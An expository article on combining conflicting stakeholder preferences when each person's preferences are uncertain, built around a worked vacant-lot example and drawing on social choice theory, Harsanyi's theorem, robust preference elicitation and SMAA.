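# Combining Conflicting Stakeholder Preferences When the Preferences Are Uncertain

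## Disagreement between people and uncertainty about each person

Preference aggregation is the task of making one choice for several people who want different things. Economists and philosophers study it in social choice theory, political scientists study it in voting theory, and engineers face it when a design has to suit more than one client. Most textbook rules require a complete and accurate list of what everyone wants, which real choosers seldom have. For example, a town council that surveys residents about a vacant lot will get short answers from some, contradictory answers from others and none from most, and it still has to decide what to build.

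The council's residents disagree with each other, and the council is also uncertain about what each resident wants. Asking residents better questions reduces the uncertainty, but they would still disagree even if the council knew exactly what each of them wanted. Resolving that disagreement requires a judgment about whose interests should give way, and how far.

### Three people and a vacant lot

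Suppose the council has three options: Park, Housing, and Mixed (a smaller park beside fewer flats). The stakeholders, the people or groups whose preferences should count in the decision, are Ana, Ben, and Carla. Each number below shows how good a stakeholder finds an option, on a common scale from 0 to 10. The council knows Ana's and Ben's rows, but it has two possible rows for Carla and doesn't know which is correct.

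| Stakeholder | Park | Mixed | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Carla, if she likes parks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Carla, if she likes housing | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The four rows of numbers here describe three people, because Carla has one row for each of her two possible tastes. Applying a familiar rule for combining preferences to all four rows would treat her as two people. For example, if we count one vote for the favourite in each row, Park and Housing tie with two votes each. But Carla has only one vote, so whichever option she prefers wins by two votes to one. The tie is therefore wrong in every case the council considers possible.

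Summing over the rows has the same problem. Carla has half the rows although she is a third of the town. If the council had been less sure about her and written down ten rows, she would have ten of the twelve, so she would gain influence because the council knew less about her. If the council then ruled out nine of those rows, Ana's share would jump from a twelfth to a third, although nobody had learned anything about Ana. Giving each of Carla's two rows half a vote would fix this, but it requires knowing which rows belong to the same person, and it treats her two possible tastes as equally likely.

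*Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) also pools disagreement between people with uncertainty about one person. It develops a method for choosing when preferences are ambiguous, either because stakeholders cannot reach a consensus or because there is too little information about a single decision maker. The method uses one set of possible preference functions for both cases and scores each option by the least favourable function in the set.

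Pooling doesn't change the result under that way of scoring, because the lowest number in a column of the table is the same whether one searches all four rows at once or goes person by person. But the chooser must then accept two kinds of caution together, caution about misjudging Carla and special concern for whoever fares worst. A council might want to add up everyone's benefits and still protect itself against being wrong about Carla, which a pooled set gives it no way to do.

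The remedy is to keep people together in profiles, each containing one ranking, or one row of numbers, for every stakeholder. The town has two possible profiles of three people, which differ only in Carla's row. Differences within a profile represent disagreement, and having more than one possible profile represents uncertainty. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work set the agenda for modern social choice theory, used multiple profiles because he wanted a rule that people could adopt before knowing one another's tastes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Such a rule has to handle more profiles when people know less in advance.

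### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most ordinary cause is that the chooser has asked too few questions. Suppose Carla has answered only one, and said that she would rather have the council toss a coin between Park and Housing than build Mixed. Both of her rows fit this answer, since an even chance of 9 and 1 averages 5, and she gives Mixed a 4 either way. One more question would settle the matter. Haskell and colleagues count scarce observations among the reasons why a chooser cannot write down one exact preference function. They add that the difficulty grows when options have several attributes, because it is not obvious how much the value of one attribute should depend on the level of another. (How much Carla wants trees may depend on how many neighbours would share them.)

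Asking more questions can create a new difficulty, because people contradict themselves. Experimenters who asked people to compare options two at a time often found cycles, in which somebody picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proposed in 1954 that such a person prefers whichever option does better on more of her criteria, much as a committee decides by majority vote. No single row of numbers can reproduce a cycle, so the chooser has to discount at least one of her answers. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) allowed readers to replace people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, the preferences they would show with perfect information and perfect logic. This removes the contradictions, but nobody can observe true preferences directly, so the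 chooser has more to guess.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) distinguishes people who are intrinsically indecisive, and so cannot rank certain options, from people whose preferences are complete but only partly known to an observer. In either case, a theorist may give one person a set of utility functions, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) does for everyone it models. The cases differ in how useful further inquiry is. If Carla knows what she wants, the council can ask her. If she is torn, her two rows may already describe her accurately, leaving the council nothing more to learn by asking.

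Varying answers are not enough on their own to establish why they vary. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) deals with people who label texts and images to train computer systems. It lists reasons why their labels vary, including ambiguous items, an annotator's own uncertainty and genuine disagreement.

Economists face the same difficulty with random utility models, which use a probability distribution over preferences to explain why choices vary. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) interprets such a model as describing either one person whose preferences fluctuate or a population of people whose preferences are fixed but different. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) likewise separates variation within one individual from variation across a diverse group, and models the latter. So if a ballot box holds sixty unsigned slips for Park and forty for Housing, the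 hundred voters may all have firm preferences, all be wavering, or be a mix of the two. A single unsigned count can't distinguish these cases, but signed slips collected on two occasions would help.

When nobody has asked a person what she prefers, the chooser has to infer her preferences from her circumstances and from what other people say. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as estimating a general psychological law that connects a person's traits and situation with the satisfaction she gets. He thought we know very little about that law and should expect significant errors, especially when we judge people whose cultural and social background is far from our own. If Carla never received the survey, both of her rows are guesses, and her actual preferences may be ones that the council has not considered.

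### Why rankings are not enough

The least demanding kind of profile is a list of rankings. Ana ranks Park above Mixed and Mixed above Housing, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. The Pareto principle is a natural requirement on any rule for combining rankings. Under this principle, if every stakeholder finds one option at least as good as another, the group must too. Arrow used a version for strict preferences, under which the group must strictly prefer one option to another whenever every stakeholder does. This version is one of a set of requirements that no rule can meet together.

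Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, with ties allowed. No such rule can rank one option above another whenever everyone does, rank each pair solely by how people rank that pair, and avoid a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If Carla likes parks, she and Ana rank the options the same way but value the compromise differently, and their choices between lotteries show this difference. In this literature, a lottery is any prospect that yields outcomes with given probabilities, such as a coin toss between Park and Housing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted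 by their probabilities. The coin toss is worth 5 to both Ana and a park-loving Carla, but Mixed is worth 6 to Ana and only 4 to Carla, so Ana chooses Mixed and Carla chooses the coin toss.

Not everybody has a utility function in this sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person has one if her preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms. Harsanyi's 1955 paper used a version by the economist Jacob Marschak. The person must be able to rank all lotteries. If she places one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good to her as the one in between. And if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she must remain indifferent when somebody mixes each of them, in the same proportions, with a third. (Marschak also required at least four prospects of which no two are equally good to her, a technical condition.)

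Utility functions do not get around Arrow's result on their own. Multiply all of Ana's numbers by ten, and her preferences over lotteries stay exactly as they were, so 100, 60 and 0 describe her as well as 10, 6 and 0 do. Add the larger numbers to Ben's and Carla's, however, and Ana decides everything. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense at all. Amartya Sen later showed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that an impossibility remains even when a rule may use numerical utilities, as long as nobody can compare them between people. (Numbers are not the only way out. If people share a common language of grades, such as "good" and "poor", ranking options by their median grade satisfies the analogues of Arrow's conditions.)

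### Comparing and adding utilities

Harsanyi insists on distinguishing two ways of comparing utility between people. One compares levels, such as whether Ben is better off with a park than Ana is with housing. The other compares differences, such as whether Ben would gain more from a switch to housing than Ana would lose. Which comparison is needed depends on the rule used to combine preferences.

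The utilitarian rule is to choose the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities. The weights, called welfare weights, are non-negative numbers that determine how much each stakeholder's utility counts. This rule requires differences in utility to be comparable between people, because one person's gain has to offset another's loss, but each person's zero point can be set anywhere. Maximin is to choose the option whose worst result is best. When "worst" means the worst-off person, the rule requires levels of utility to be comparable between people. "Worst" can also range over one person's possible preferences, or over both people and possible preferences, and these are different rules with different justifications.

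Many economists reject such comparisons. Lionel Robbins argued influentially against them in the 1930s because nobody has access to another person's mind. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them, and so does Harsanyi, who points out that we all make them. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. The answer may be mistaken, but that doesn't make the judgment meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that some cases are hard, such as admirers of an esoteric art form who may be deceiving themselves about their enjoyment. To add up the columns in the town's table, the council has to make the substantial assumption that a point for Ana matters exactly as much as a point for Ben.

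Why add them up at all, rather than combine them in some other way? Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is the best-known answer. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its assumptions. Every stakeholder's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the Pareto principle connects the individual preferences with the group's. Then, for any lottery p, the group's utility W has the form

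W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the stakeholders' utility functions, a₁ to aₙ are welfare weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

In outline, the formula follows from the Pareto principle and the axioms of expected utility. If each person gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, and by the Pareto principle so is the group. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the individual expected utilities. When two lotteries are mixed half and half, each person's expected utility for the mixture is the average of her expected utilities for the two lotteries. The same is true for the group, since it also obeys the axioms. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, meets both conditions. The Pareto principle then allows us to choose weights that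 are not negative.

The assumption about the group is perhaps the most open to dispute. Leaving Carla aside, the council could judge every prospect by the expected utility of whoever does worse, Ana or Ben. Park would then score 3 and Housing 0. A coin toss between them gives Ana an expected utility of 5 and Ben 6.5, so it scores 5, better than either outcome for certain. This violates the axioms, under which a mixture can never be better than the best of its parts. Yet a council might well think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both residents a chance. Peter Diamond applied egalitarian objections to choices under risk in 1967, and Mongin and Pivato treat the resulting debate as a major problem in its own right. Anyone who finds the coin toss fairer has a reason to reject the premise about the group, and with it the argument for the weighted sum.

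The theorem also assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities, but Ana and Ben may disagree about how likely the developer is to finish the flats. Mongin proved in 1995 that the result no longer holds when people differ in both their tastes and their beliefs. Suppose that two people and the group each maximize expected utility according to their own probabilities, that the Pareto principle holds, and that the two people agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects. Then the two people can have different utility functions only if their probabilities are identical.

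It also does not fix the weights, which need not be equal. Rescaling a utility function changes the weights, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the chooser has settled on a common scale. Even on a fixed scale, the weights may not be unique. For example, when two people have identical utility functions, only the sum of their weights matters.

Sen and others raised a deeper doubt about what the numbers measure. Ana's preference for Mixed over the coin toss might show that she enjoys the compromise, or only that she dislikes gambling. She would make the same choice in either case, and the axioms do not distinguish between the two explanations. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this kind of doubt the standard objection: if the numbers have no connection with well-being, their sum is not obviously utilitarian. Mongin and Pivato hold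 that the critics have shown that the axioms do not guarantee the utilitarian reading, but not that the reading is false, and that further axioms would support it.

For the council there is a more immediate obstacle. The theorem starts from one known utility function for each stakeholder, and the council has two for Carla. It can apply the theorem within each profile, and it then has two group utility functions with no instruction for choosing between them. (An extension by Danan and colleagues covers people who cannot rank every pair of options, at the cost of a more complicated conclusion.)

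With equal weights, the totals for Park, Mixed and Housing are 22, 15 and 11 if Carla likes parks, and 14, 15 and 19 if she likes housing. So the utilitarian rule ranks Park first in the first profile and Housing first in the second. Mixed never ranks first, but its total is the same in both profiles. Averages, worst-case rules and votes will give different answers about what the council should build.

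## How uncertain preferences are written down

The council's two rows for Carla form a utility set, which is the set of all utility functions that one stakeholder might have, given what the chooser knows. For the whole town, the equivalent is an uncertainty set, which contains every profile that the chooser treats as possible. A chooser can also record partial knowledge as an incomplete ranking, a range of weights on criteria, or a probability distribution. These formats need different information, and a format that is too coarse loses some of what the council knows.

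### Sets of utility functions

If Carla is torn, her preference is incomplete. It leaves some pairs of options unranked because the functions in her utility set disagree about them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that utility theory could cover such people but gave no details, as Leonetti notes in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022). Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked out the idea in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). Their expected multi-utility theorem keeps the standard axioms except the requirement that a person rank every pair of lotteries.

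Her preferences must still be transitive, so that if she finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, she finds p at least as good as r. They must satisfy independence, which means that mixing p and q in the same proportions with a third lottery does not disturb her ranking of them. And they must be continuous: a ranking that holds all the way along two converging sequences of lotteries must hold at their limits too. A preference with these properties has a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

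p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here p ≿ q means that she finds p at least as good as q, and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under the function u. (The theorem assumes that the outcomes form a compact space, which any finite list does. For lotteries with finitely many possible results, Leonetti proves that the formula also works for any countable set of outcomes, but not for uncountable ones.)

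For Carla's two rows, the formula ranks the coin toss between Park and Housing above Mixed, because the coin toss gives her 5 in both rows and Mixed gives her 4. The formula leaves Park and Housing unranked.

More than one set can represent the same preference. No ranking changes if one multiplies a function in U by a positive number, adds a constant to it, or includes mixtures of the functions in the set. For example, the average of Carla's rows is 5 for Park, 4 for Mixed and 5 for Housing, and adding this row to her set makes no difference to the formula. But someone with that row is indifferent between Park and Housing, and the council is sure that Carla is not. The extra row is therefore harmless if she is torn, but if she has a definite taste that the council doesn't know, it adds a possibility that the council had ruled out.

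If the council kept only the average row, it would still have every ranking Carla makes. The economist Robert Aumann looked for a single function with this property in 1962. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, an early draft of the multi-utility paper that circulated under a pseudonym as Manolo (2002), explains that nobody can recover the original preference from such a function. For example, the average row makes Park and Housing equally good, although Carla had not ranked them.

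If the chances are uncertain too, one can pair each utility function with a probability assignment. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) credits Galaabaatar and Karni with representing preferences by a set of such pairs. This would suit Ana if she were unsure both how much she dislikes the flats and whether the developer will finish them.

### Rankings, weights and probabilities

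A partial ranking needs only the pairs that the council can order with confidence. Carla's two rows order all three pairs of options in opposite ways, so her partial ranking is blank. A blank ranking is compatible with all six ways of ordering three options, but her utility set allows only two, Park–Mixed–Housing and the reverse. Mixed comes second in both, but a partial ranking cannot record this because it is not a comparison between two options. It also omits her choice of the coin toss over Mixed and all other information about the strength of her preferences. Partial rankings are still the natural format for elections in which voters rank only some of the candidates.

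Uncertain preferences can also be written as uncertain weights on criteria. Suppose the council scores each option for green space and for homes, giving Park 9 and 1, Mixed 4 and 4, and Housing 1 and 9. If Carla puts weight w on green space and 1 − w on homes, her utilities are 1 + 8w for Park, 4 for Mixed and 9 − 8w for Housing. Her utility set then contains the utilities for every w from 0 to 1, with her two rows at the ends. With more criteria the range of weights becomes a region, and Haskell and colleagues mention models in which the weights may lie anywhere in a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This method is attractive because the number of unknowns depends on the number of criteria, not the number of options.

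This approach assumes that a weighted sum describes the person's preferences, which is false for Ana. Every value of w makes the coin toss worth 5 and Mixed worth 4, yet Ana prefers Mixed. Asking her to compare the three options two at a time would not reveal the mistake, because a weight close to 1 reproduces her ranking.

None of these formats records how likely Carla's possible tastes are. A probability distribution over utility functions does. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, describe a family of Bayesian methods that start from a prior distribution and update it after each answer. Suppose the council thinks that Carla's two tastes are equally likely, and that she would sign a petition for the park with probability 0.6 if she likes parks and 0.2 if she likes housing. If she signs, the probability that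 she likes parks rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A utility set can't represent evidence of this kind, because it must either keep both rows or drop one too early. But to use a distribution, the council had to supply the prior and both signing rates, and it may have had no basis for any of them. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) list not having to estimate a distribution as an advantage of sets.

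A set can also grow out of a single best guess. In *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, Wu and Xu (2022) start from one nominal utility function and admit every function within a fixed distance of it. The chooser then has to decide how large the distance should be, which depends on how good the guess is. (Another way is to build the set from the answers of a sample of people, and then the size of the sample matters.)

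### Turning answers into constraints

The most common way to build a utility set is to start with a large set and remove the part that each answer rules out. Suppose the council knows less about Carla than the table shows. It fixes her value for Mixed at 4 as a benchmark and lets her values for Park, p, and Housing, h, each be anything from 0 to 10. The possible pairs (p, h) form a square with an area of 100.

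The council asks whether she would rather have the coin toss or Mixed, and she chooses the coin toss. Her answer means that ½p + ½h ≥ 4, or

p + h ≥ 8.

This removes the corner of the square where she likes neither Park nor Housing, a triangle with an area of 32, and leaves 68. Then the council asks whether she prefers Park or Housing. If she says Park,

p ≥ h,

which cuts the remaining area in half, to 34. Her park-loving row, with p = 9 and h = 1, satisfies both constraints. Her housing-loving row, with p = 1 and h = 9, satisfies the coin-toss constraint but fails the other.

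Both constraints are linear because they only multiply each unknown utility by a known number and add the results. Each further answer therefore cuts the set along a straight line. In higher dimensions, the cuts are flat surfaces and the set is a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. The same procedure works on criterion weights. For example, if Carla prefers Park to Mixed, then 1 + 8w ≥ 4, so w is at least 3/8.

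A single careless answer could remove Carla's true utility function for good, and a cycle of strict preferences would leave no function at all. Vayanos and colleagues therefore allow for errors. In their approach the constraints become

½p + ½h ≥ 4 − ε₁ and p ≥ h − ε₂, with ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ Γ,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are non-negative errors and Γ is a budget for their total. With a budget of 1, Carla might have p = 6 and h = 6.5, since she would need an error of only 0.5 to have said Park. The housing-loving row would need an error of 8, so it stays out. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the budget that covers them with a given probability grows with the square root of the number of questions.

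Bertsimas and O'Hair had earlier limited the number of wrong answers instead of the total size of the errors. Allowing one wrong answer would bring back the row that strongly favors housing. Vayanos and colleagues consider their version more realistic because people are most likely to contradict themselves when two options are nearly equal to them. That seems right when people hesitate, but their version gives little protection if Carla ticked the wrong box.

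### Choosing the next question

Surveys of this kind usually stop at around ten questions because respondents get tired, so it matters which ones the chooser asks. In market research, Toubia and co-authors developed an early method for choosing questions, called the polyhedral method, to learn how much shoppers value each feature of a product. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out its steps.

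The method first computes the analytic centre of the current polyhedron, a point well inside it, and the longest axis through that point. The axis meets the boundary at two points, each representing a possible set of tastes. For each set, the method finds the product that a shopper with those tastes would like best, among products whose value at the central tastes is below some limit. Without a limit, both shoppers might want the product with every feature. If the two products are the same, the method draws another limit. The respondent then chooses between the two products, and her answer cuts the polyhedron.

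Carla's square shows why this works. After she chooses the coin toss over Mixed, the longest axis of the remaining area runs from the side where she prefers Park to the side where she prefers Housing, so the natural next question is "Park or Housing?"

Vayanos and colleagues object that a smaller set does not necessarily lead to a better decision. They choose the question that most improves the eventual recommendation, even if the answer is the least helpful one. For one person, this amounts to solving

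max over questions, min over answers, max over options x, min over u still possible, of u(x).

If we consider only Carla, with her two original rows, Mixed guarantees her a utility of 4 before we ask any questions, while Park and Housing each guarantee only 1. Asking whether she prefers the coin toss or Mixed doesn't help, because she would give the same answer under either row. Asking whether she prefers Park or Housing raises the guarantee to 9, whichever she chooses.

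That gain depends on what the set contains. If the council adds all the mixtures of the two rows, Carla might have 5 for Park and 5 for Housing, and she could give either answer. Asking the question now raises the guarantee only from 4 to 5, and the council can guarantee her 5 without asking anything if it is willing to toss a coin. Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that when the available recommendations form a convex set, as lotteries do, and the utility set is a polyhedron, no question can improve the worst case. Questions can still help in every other case, so a chooser who cares only about guarantees may undervalue them.

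Johnston and colleagues tested the method on 193 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers had simulated the 25 policies from British data and described each by 16 features, such as the life-years saved and the survival rate of each age group. Everyone answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles in between. The researchers had worked out the best next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, so that they could show each question without delay.

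For each set of answers, the researchers then computed the policy with the highest guaranteed utility. The guarantee averaged 0.60 with the robust questions and 0.52 with the random ones. These figures depend on the method's own assumptions, including that utility is a weighted sum of the features, so a better test is the last question, which asked participants to choose between the two recommended policies. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 chose the other. (The "21%" improvement in the paper's abstract is this margin of 33 people out of 155, not a gain in utility.) The advantage is modest. The participants were mostly under 40 and had attended college, and officials who have to live with their choice might answer differently.

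### The scale problem

Carla's answers determine her utility function only up to an origin and a unit, no matter which questions the council asks. She would give the same answers with her original row of 9, 4 and 1 as with a row of 6.5, 4 and 2.5, which halves every distance from Mixed. In the town's total, however, Park leads Housing by 11 points with the original row and by only 7 with the compressed one.

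Wu and Xu show that the problem arises even for one person when she adds utility to something else. A standard formula for dividing an uncertain income between the present and the future adds the cash she spends now, at face value, to the expected utility of the rest. Replacing her utility function u with 100u leaves her preferences unchanged but can change the division the formula gives. They solve this by applying u to present spending too, so that a change of unit multiplies both terms by the same number. This doesn't help the council, because Ana's unit and Ben's can change independently.

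Vayanos and colleagues list several ways to fix the unit for one person. For example, the weights can be non-negative and sum to 1, or a benchmark option can have a utility of exactly 1. Such a convention is enough for a recommendation to that person, but does not show that her unit is worth the same as anyone else's. For the common scale that the town's total requires, a simple convention is to give each person's worst option 0 and her best option 1. The rescaled utility of an option x is

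(u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

Ben's utility for Mixed, for example, becomes (5 − 3) / (10 − 3), or about 0.286. The whole table becomes:

| | Park | Mixed | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.286 | 1 |
| Carla, if she likes parks | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Carla, if she likes housing | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| **Total if Carla likes parks** | 2 | 1.26 | 1 |
| **Total if Carla likes housing** | 1 | 1.26 | 2 |

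Park still has the highest total if Carla likes parks, and Housing does if she likes housing. On the original scale, Park led Mixed by 7 points in one profile and Housing led Mixed by 4 in the other, but both leads are now 0.74. Choosing the convention means choosing welfare weights, because rescaling has divided Ana's numbers by 10, Ben's by 7 and Carla's by 8. A point on the original scale now counts about 1.4 times as much for Ben as for Ana.

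One can defend the rescaling as a form of equal treatment, since everyone has the same range to gain or lose. But if Ben has less at stake, the rescaling hides that. It can also make the result depend on which other options are included. With only Ana and Ben, Park beats Housing by 13 to 10 on the original scale, but after rescaling they tie at 1 each. Adding a car park that both rate at 0 widens Ben's range from 7 to 10, which raises his rescaled utility for Park to 0.3, so Park wins by 1.3 to 1. The car park breaks the tie even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about Park or Housing.

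The convention also turns Carla's original park-loving row and the compressed one into the same row of 1, 0.375 and 0. This removes a difference that could never show up in her choices, but it also prevents the council from using other evidence about how much she cares, such as her living across the street from the lot.

### Joint and separate uncertainty

Listing only the lowest and highest utility that each option might have for a person is simpler than keeping a set of whole functions, but it loses information about which utilities can occur together. Carla's intervals would be 1 to 9 for Park, 4 for Mixed, and 1 to 9 for Housing. These intervals allow Park and Housing to both have a utility of 1. The coin toss would then be worth 1 to her, less than Mixed, but Carla has already said that she prefers the coin toss. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern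 utilities*, call the missing information "utility correlations". They show that two utility sets can differ in these correlations even if they have the same interval for every option, and even for every lottery.

A similar loss can occur between people. Suppose the council knows that one of two neighbours is a keen footballer and the other hates noise, but not which is which. A football pitch would be worth 8 to the footballer and 2 to the other, so the total is 10 in either case. A joint uncertainty set, which lists whole profiles, contains just these two cases. If the council instead writes "8 or 2" separately for each neighbour, it also allows for two footballers, with a total of 16, and two noise-haters, with a total of 4. If it then judges each option by its lowest possible total, it will choose a flower bed with a certain total of 6 over the pitch, although the pitch is better in both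 cases that can actually occur.

Separate sets still have practical advantages. The council can build them by questioning people one at a time, and a hundred people with two possible rows each need only two hundred rows, whereas a joint set could contain up to 2¹⁰⁰ profiles. The lowest possible total is also easy to find, because it is the sum of each person's lowest utility. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) introduces a related simplification, called rectangularity, for sets of utility functions that span several stages. Under moderate conditions, and when a person's utility function can depend on what has happened so far, the worst-case problem can be solved one stage at a time, starting from the last.

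Separate sets include every profile in the joint set, so they can err only on the cautious side, by including extra profiles. Only Carla's row is uncertain in the town's table, so the two kinds of set are the same there. The distinction does not affect an expected total, even with the two neighbours. If each of them is equally likely to be the footballer, the pitch has an expected utility of 5 for each and an expected total of 10, whether or not the council records how their tastes are connected.

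## Averaging over what people might want

If the council is willing to assign a probability to each of Carla's possible tastes, it can go back to adding up utilities. For each option, it multiplies each of her two possible utilities by the probability of the corresponding taste and uses the sum as her utility. It then adds her utility to everyone else's. Boutilier (2003) calls this kind of average "expected expected utility" because it averages over both what an option might lead to and what the person might want.

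Let p be the probability that Carla likes parks. Her expected utility is 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p for Park, 4 for Mixed, and 1p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p for Housing. With Ana's and Ben's numbers added, the expected totals are:

- Park: 14 + 8p
- Mixed: 15
- Housing: 19 − 8p

Park and Housing tie with an expected total of 16.5 when p = 5/16. Housing has the highest expected total when p is lower, and Park has the highest when p is higher. Mixed never has the highest expected total, since even at the tie it is 1.5 points behind.

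The threshold is below one half because Ana and Ben together favour Park by 13 points to 10, so Carla has to be quite likely to want housing before she outweighs them. On the rescaled table, where everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, Ana's and Ben's preferences cancel out. The expected totals are 1 + p, 1.26 and 2 − p, and the choice switches at p = 1/2. A council that puts p at 0.4 would build the park on the original scale and the flats on the rescaled one.

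The threshold also shows when it is worth learning more about Carla. In the petition example, the council starts at p = 1/2, which rises to 0.75 if she signs and falls to 1/3 if she doesn't. Both values are above 5/16, so on the original scale the council builds the park either way and could have skipped the petition. On the rescaled table, whether it builds the park depends on her signature.

### When a person's average is enough

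With fixed welfare weights, the expected total depends only on each person's mean utility:

E[a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)] = a₁E[u₁(x)] + … + aₙE[uₙ(x)].

So the council can replace Carla's two rows with one row of averages. If she has an even chance of getting 9 or 1 from the park, she counts exactly as much as if she were certain to get 5. This keeps the calculation small, because a hundred uncertain stakeholders need only a hundred rows.

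The averages make sense only if a point means the same under both of Carla's tastes. Boutilier warns that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how one represents the utility function, and the problem appears even with one person. If the council considers only Carla and puts p at 0.4, her expected utility is 4.2 for Park and 5.8 for Housing. Multiplying her park-loving row by ten changes none of the preferences it describes, but it raises Park to 36.6 and Housing only to 9.4, so the recommendation switches from Housing to Park.

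Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, describes an observer who chooses for other people without knowing how they feel about the options. He notes that nobody can separate her beliefs from her utilities by watching what she chooses. For example, an observer who thinks the town's two profiles equally likely makes the same choices as one who gives the park-loving profile a probability of 1/3 but counts every point in it double. The council therefore has to defend its probabilities and its common scale separately. A record of how often people like Carla want parks would support the probability but would not establish the scale.

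Uncertainty still affects the result when a rule is sensitive to inequality. Suppose the council adds the square roots of utilities to give priority to people who are badly off, so that a rise from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 9. Let p be 1/3. Carla's mean utility for Park is then 3.67, and its square root is 1.91. But the mean of the square roots is only 1.67, because the square root is 3 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Ana and Ben add 4.89, so Park scores 6.81 if the council uses Carla's average row and 6.56 if it keeps both rows. Mixed scores 6.69 either way, and Housing scores below 6. The council therefore chooses Park if it uses the average row and Mixed if it keeps both rows.

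Keeping the rows separate seems right if Carla knows what she wants and only the council is unsure. She will get 9 or 1 from the park, never 3.67, so the average row matches neither of her possible preferences. A council that cares about inequality should score each profile first and then average the scores. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) argues more broadly that Harsanyi's weighted average, which underlies most applied welfare work, may overlook important distributional considerations even though the axioms behind it look attractive.

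### Counting the preferences that favour each option

In some public decisions, the analyst has no information about preferences but can still use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) presented the technique in *SMAA* for groups of decision makers who need not express any preferences. The analyst considers every possible set of weights on the criteria and records which option is best under each. An option's acceptability is the share of possible weights that make it best. If the facts about the options are also uncertain, the analyst can enter them as probability distributions.

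Carla's utilities were also 1 + 8w, 4 and 9 − 8w when she put weight w on green space and the rest on homes. The town's totals are therefore the same as before, with w in place of p. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Park is best for 68.75% of the weights, Housing for 31.25% and Mixed for none. (Treating p itself as uniform gives the same shares, but they then describe opinions the council might hold about Carla. If she has only her two original rows, at even odds, Park and Housing get 50% each.)

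Analysts also count how often each option comes second or third. With many criteria they do this by simulation, drawing weights at random thousands of times, but the town's shares are easy to calculate:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 68.75% | 18.75% | 12.5% |
| Mixed | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Housing | 31.25% | 18.75% | 50% |

Public bodies in Finland have used the technique on real projects. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*, applied it to options for developing Helsinki's cargo harbour, alongside the environmental impact assessment. They could not use the decision makers' preferences, so they described the typical weights that would lead to each solution. In the vacant lot example, the average weight on green space is about 0.66 where Park wins and 0.16 where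 Housing wins. A council member can judge which figure better matches the priorities of the residents she knows.

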